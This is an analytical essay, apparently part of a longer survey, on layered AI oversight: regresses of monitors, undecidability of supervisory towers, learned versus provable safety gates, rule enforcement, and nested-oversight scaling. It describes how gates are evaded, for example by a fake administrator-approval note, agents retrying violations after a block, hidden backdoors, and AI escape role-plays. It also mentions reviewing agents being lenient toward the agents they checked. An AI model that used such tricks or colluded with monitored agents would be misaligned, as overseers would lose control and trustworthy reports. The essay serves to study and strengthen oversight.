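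Suppose the fine for a false accusation is 100. A monitor who discovers one needs a reward of at least 100 for reporting it, or the liar can offer a larger bribe to keep the monitor silent. But a reward of 100 tempts the monitor to accuse people without investigating. If the next monitor always investigates and catches 80% of these false accusations, the fine has to be at least 125 to remove the temptation. The next monitor then needs a reward of 125 and faces a fine of about 156 for lying. After ten steps, the figures exceed 900.

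If rewards have an upper limit, some monitor along the chain has no reason to investigate honestly. The monitor before that one can then lie without risk, and by the same reasoning so can every earlier monitor. Strulovici concludes that truthful monitoring needs unlimited rewards or punishments, or else monitors with ethical motives.

The proof assumes that investigations sometimes fail and that any two neighbours in the chain can make a deal. The basic model also assumes that nobody investigates a monitor who reports that there was nothing to find. When Strulovici lets the next monitor investigate such reports too, the result holds only if investigations are fairly unreliable. The result may therefore not apply to real inspectorates, but adding levels is a poor substitute for having honest people at some of them.

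### What changes when the monitor is a trained model

The contract works only because Bob wants his wage, whereas a deployed model gets no reward for a correct verdict. Developers can use planted cases to measure the model's errors, but this changes its behaviour only if they train it on the results. That training reinforces whatever behaviour scored well, which may be careful checking or recognising planted cases by their style.

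The theory also assumes that the monitor can do the job if it tries. A higher wage might make Bob count more carefully, but no reward can help a supervisor tell a malicious upload from a routine one without the necessary records.

Models can also be lenient without being bribed. METR's analysis agents often sided with the agents they reviewed, although nobody offered them anything. Models can also fail together without communicating, so keeping the monitored agent from talking to the monitor wouldn't be enough.

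Strulovici assumes that monitors have no ethical motives, while developers try to train models to report honestly even when nobody rewards it. If the training has worked, the chain of supervisors can end with such a model. But someone has to check whether it has worked, which again raises the question of how far to trust the checker.

Part of Rahman's idea carries over well. Ann doesn't have to be good at counting, because she knows what she took. Similarly, someone who would never find a subtle flaw in a large codebase may still be able to plant one and see whether the supervisor reports it. People can therefore be useful as the final supervisors in a chain of systems that read faster and know more than they do, as long as they can create the kinds of violation that matter. Only asking them to approve things is much weaker, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed. If they work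 for a company that profits from lenient checks, outside assessors may need to plant the violations instead.

### A tower of supervisors that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no number of AI supervisors can end the regress. The argument starts from Rice's theorem (1953). By that theorem, if a property of program behavior holds for some programs and not others, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the property holds.

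To see why, take any program $x$ and input $w$, and write a new program that first runs $x$ on $w$ and then, if $x$ finishes, behaves safely. If $x$ never finishes, the new program never does anything, and we count that as unsafe. An algorithm that could recognise every safe program could then tell whether $x$ finishes on $w$. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. (If doing nothing counts as safe, the same proof works with unsafe behaviour after $x$ finishes.)

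Gumbau Mezquita extends this to programs that rewrite themselves. Let $\Phi$ turn each program into its next version, and suppose that the next version's behaviour depends only on the current version's behaviour. Then "$\Phi$ keeps this program safe if it was safe and unsafe if it was unsafe" is again a property of what the program does. If $\Phi$ makes at least one safe program unsafe, and the program that does nothing is unsafe both before and after the change, then some programs have the property and others lack it. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can then decide which programs have it.

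In the supervisory tower, $M_0$ is the AI to be controlled, $M_1$ verifies $M_0$, $M_2$ verifies $M_1$, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that every supervisor is Turing-complete (able to carry out any computation), because otherwise it couldn't represent everything the system below it might do. The supervisors also rewrite themselves in ways that could make them unsafe. The result about $\Phi$ then applies to each of them. Each added supervisor has the same problem as the one it was meant to certify, so every finite tower has an uncertified supervisor at the top, and an infinite tower never reaches a certified level.

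Undecidability means that no single algorithm can correctly answer every question in an infinite family, but particular questions may still be easy. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, but a program that prints "hello" and exits clearly does. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the supervisor at the top of a particular tower is impossible to certify, and developers can choose one that is easy to verify.

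A supervisor also needn't rewrite itself. Developers can freeze it, test it, and test each new version before putting it to work. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, though the check may take impractically long. Certifying one version after another doesn't guarantee anything about future versions, as Gumbau Mezquita objects, but the operator needs a version's certificate only before that version starts work. A system that keeps changing can still have a lasting guarantee if it is allowed to make only changes from a restricted list. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this too, but says the system would lose some ability to improve.

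The paper also argues that a weaker, simpler supervisor can miss violations, because a supervisor that always finishes its check can examine only part of what the agent might do. For example, a supervisor might test the agent on 3,000 inputs fixed in advance. A change to the agent could make it delete a database on some other input without affecting its behaviour on those 3,000, and the supervisor would return the same verdict as before. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a supervisor is either too weak to detect every violation or too powerful to be certified itself.

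The first half of that argument is right about tests on a fixed list. An unpredictable random sample is harder to evade, though it gives only a statistical guarantee. But a gate that checks every action before it runs doesn't have to predict anything. A rule that blocks all deletions of the database will stop this deletion, even though it is far simpler than the agent and can't represent most of what the agent might do. However, the rule also blocks harmless deletions.

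### Learned gates and proved ones

Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, compares classifiers with a provable check on a system that repeatedly changes its own parameters. A gate accepts or rejects each change. Let $\delta_n$ be the chance that the gate accepts the $n$th change if it is unsafe, and $\text{TPR}_n$ the chance that the gate accepts it if it is safe. Scrivens requires both

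$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \delta_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \text{TPR}_n = \infty.$$

A finite sum of $\delta_n$ limits the total risk over an endless run, and an infinite sum of $\text{TPR}_n$ lets the system keep improving.

These goals conflict if safe and unsafe changes can look alike to the gate. In that case $\text{TPR}_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta}$ for some constants $C$ and $\beta < 1$, so a gate that accepts fewer unsafe changes must also accept fewer safe ones. Suppose $\delta_n = 1/n^2$ and $\beta = 0.75$. Then $\text{TPR}_n$ is at most $C/n^{1.5}$, and the sum of $1/n^{1.5}$ over all $n$ is about 2.6. Even if every proposed change were safe, the gate would accept at most about $2.6\,C$ of them on average, however long it ran.

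In the main experiment, a neural network with 240 parameters steers a simulated robot past three obstacles. Random changes to the parameters stand in for self-improvement. Scrivens ran three classifier gates for 500 steps:

| Gate | Unsafe changes accepted | Safe changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once | 37% | 42% |
| Retrained every 50 steps | 2% | 1% |
| Combined with an adaptive safety boundary | 9% | 5% |

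None of the three gates met both conditions, and 15 further classifier set-ups also failed. But these were very poor gates, and two of the first three accepted a larger share of the unsafe changes than of the safe ones.

The conditions are also so strict that any classifier with a constant error rate, however small, fails them. A classifier that accepted one unsafe change in a billion would fail, even though its risk of accepting any over 500 steps would be at most one in two million. The experiments therefore don't rule out that a good classifier could guard a system for a realistic lifetime.

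The theorem doesn't cover every classifier either. In the robot experiment, a fixed simulation determines from the parameters whether a controller is safe, so no set of parameters is both safe and unsafe. Safe and unsafe changes can look alike only if the gate receives a summary of the parameters. Ten of the 15 further set-ups took all 240 parameters as input, so a perfect classifier was possible in principle. They failed because they didn't learn it from 1,000 examples.

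The provable check starts from a controller that keeps the robot at least 0.326 units from danger in a set of test runs. Scrivens estimates that the robot's path can shift by at most 44.57 units for each unit of change in the parameters. If that is a true upper limit, any change smaller than 0.326 / 44.57 = 0.0073 is safe in those runs, so the gate only has to measure the size of the change. In a series of 500 changes, the gate accepted all 500, and none was unsafe. Each check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 for the simulation.

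However, these changes were about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers had to judge. A typical change of the original size has a length of about 0.15, so this gate would have rejected nearly all of them. Using proved limits instead of estimated ones makes the safe region even smaller. In a separate test with 240 parameters, its radius shrank from 0.026 to 0.002, and with 17,408 parameters the proved radius was 0.00003. The system can still go further by moving to the edge of the region, running the full simulation again and drawing a new region there.

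Scrivens also tried the method while fine-tuning a 7.6-billion-parameter language model, again with only an estimate of the limit. "Safe" here meant passing a set of test prompts, and a stricter set of 50 prompts revealed 20 violations that a simpler set had missed. Such a proof can show that the system still passes a test, but someone has to decide whether the test measures the right thing.

### Rules that a gate can enforce

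Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies gates that judge an agent's actions before they run. The example is an assistant that sends emails and payments under three rules:

- Never email personal information to anyone who isn't on the approved list.
- Never transfer more than a fixed amount to one recipient in a day.
- Send nothing after the user revokes access.

Code can check the payment limit and the revocation rule completely. Ray proves that a gate can enforce a rule without blocking any permitted action only if each violation happens at a definite action that the gate can recognise and block. The rule "A confirmation must eventually follow every payment" doesn't meet this condition, because the payment breaks no rule when the agent makes it, and the gate can't reverse it if the confirmation never comes.

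Someone also has to check the rules, for example to find out whether a set of them can ever block anything. If the rules can use two counters that go up and down, no algorithm can answer this for every set of rules. If the counters only go up, each rule compares one counter with a fixed limit, and the rules meet a few similar restrictions, an algorithm can always answer it. Daily limits, quotas and revocation all fit within these restrictions. An operator can therefore avoid the undecidability that Gumbau Mezquita describes by choosing a less powerful rule language. An engineer may still write the wrong rule, but a second engineer can realistically check all of it.

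The email rule is harder because a model usually has to judge what counts as personal information. A statistical guarantee is still possible, but not an absolute one. If a task has 20 steps and the operator accepts a 5% chance of a violation somewhere in it, the gate may miss at most 0.25% of violations at each step. Ray sets the gate's threshold with conformal calibration, which uses known violations and assumes that future ones will be similar. With $n$ known violations, this method can't certify a miss rate below $1/(n+1)$ even if the judge catches them all, because the next violation could be the first miss. The operator therefore needs at least 399 examples to certify 0.25%.

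A gate calibrated on too few malicious examples can guarantee its limit on misses only by blocking everything. Ray tested 23 judges on 97 harmless instructions and 35 malicious ones. With a limit of 5% misses on a single decision, all 23 had to block everything. This result doesn't measure the judges' quality, because a 5% limit needs at least 19 malicious instructions for calibration, and Ray used half of the 35 at a time, which is 17 or 18. With a 10% limit, Gemma-2-9B, which no other judge significantly outperformed, missed 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

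Like the guarantees for cascades, this one doesn't hold against attackers. When Ray added a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the request, the miss rates of eight of 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points at a fixed threshold. If an operator can prove a limit on how much any such trick raises the miss rate, they can set a stricter threshold to compensate. But even a 20-point rise is far more than the 0.25% the gate could allow at each step.

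Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next. In 389 tasks that Ray ran with and without one of the gates, 29 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 22 succeeded only with it. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but a blocked agent can also try something else. Ray proves that, in general, an agent's safety with a gate can't be predicted from logs of it running without one. Two agents may have identical logs without a gate, but after a first block, one might stop and the other might attempt a new violation. A supervisor therefore has to test the gate while it is blocking actions.

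Another of Ray's results limits what a stack of judges can achieve. If the judges use only a given set of information about an action, each miss rate has a lowest possible false-alarm rate, however the judges are combined. Adding judges can bring a poor system closer to that limit, but going beyond it takes new evidence, such as a record of what the command did when it ran in a container.

### Letting the layers check one another

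The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested closing the chain into a circle. As Strulovici describes the scheme, B monitors A, C monitors how well B monitors A, and A monitors how well C monitors B, so no one goes unchecked. But each monitor then has some indirect power over their own monitor, and Strulovici objects that this invites collusion.

AI systems that supervise each other in a circle could notice when one of them breaks down or starts to judge differently from the others. But they would confirm any mistake they all share, so they still need outside evidence, such as planted cases or reports of actual damage.

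### Starting from a system people can trust

A chain of supervisors can also start with a weak model that people trust. In nested oversight, this model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely this is to succeed.

They treat each step as a game between a guard and an opponent that tries to escape oversight. Both have Elo ratings, as in chess, and the guard wins with probability

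$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{opponent}} - E_{\text{guard}})/400}}.$$

The guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal and 9% of the time when its rating is 400 points lower. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Making the steps smaller raises the chance of success at each one, but it also adds more steps that could fail.

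Suppose the strongest model is 800 points more capable than the first trusted one, and each point of general capability adds one point of skill at the game for both sides. The overall chance of success then depends on whether the guard has an advantage over an equally capable opponent:

| Steps | No advantage | Advantage of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% |
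| 8 | 0.03% | 27% |

Splitting the gap into smaller steps makes oversight more likely to fail unless the supervisor has an advantage. If it does, four steps work best, but oversight still fails two times out of three.

To get more realistic values, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against each other and measured how skill at each game rose with general capability. For general capability they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. These are the estimated chances of success for a gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps for each game:

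| Game | The guard's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one hidden enemy among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right side after two models have argued | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a short program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate appears to do best, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The chances are even lower for larger gaps.

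These numbers don't predict how well real supervisors would do. The opponents were instructed to misbehave, and another language model judged whether the AI in the role-play had escaped. In the code game, a backdoor only had to get past automated tests and the guard, so many were obvious to people. More capable opponents won that game more often because more of their backdoors worked, and the working ones were no harder to detect. A gap of 400 points is also large, since people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven. A developer might be able to use an overseer much closer in capability to the model it oversees.

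The games also leave out a step that nested oversight depends on, in which a trusted model makes the next one trustworthy. Engels and colleagues played only single rounds and multiplied the estimated chances, which assumes that the steps are independent. But a model that inherits a flaw its overseer missed may be unable to see the same flaw in its successor.

For small steps to help, an overseer needs an advantage over an equally capable opponent, and this condition is more useful than the percentages. Developers can create such an advantage by giving the overseer records that the opponent can't alter, more time to examine each action, or a view of the opponent's reasoning.
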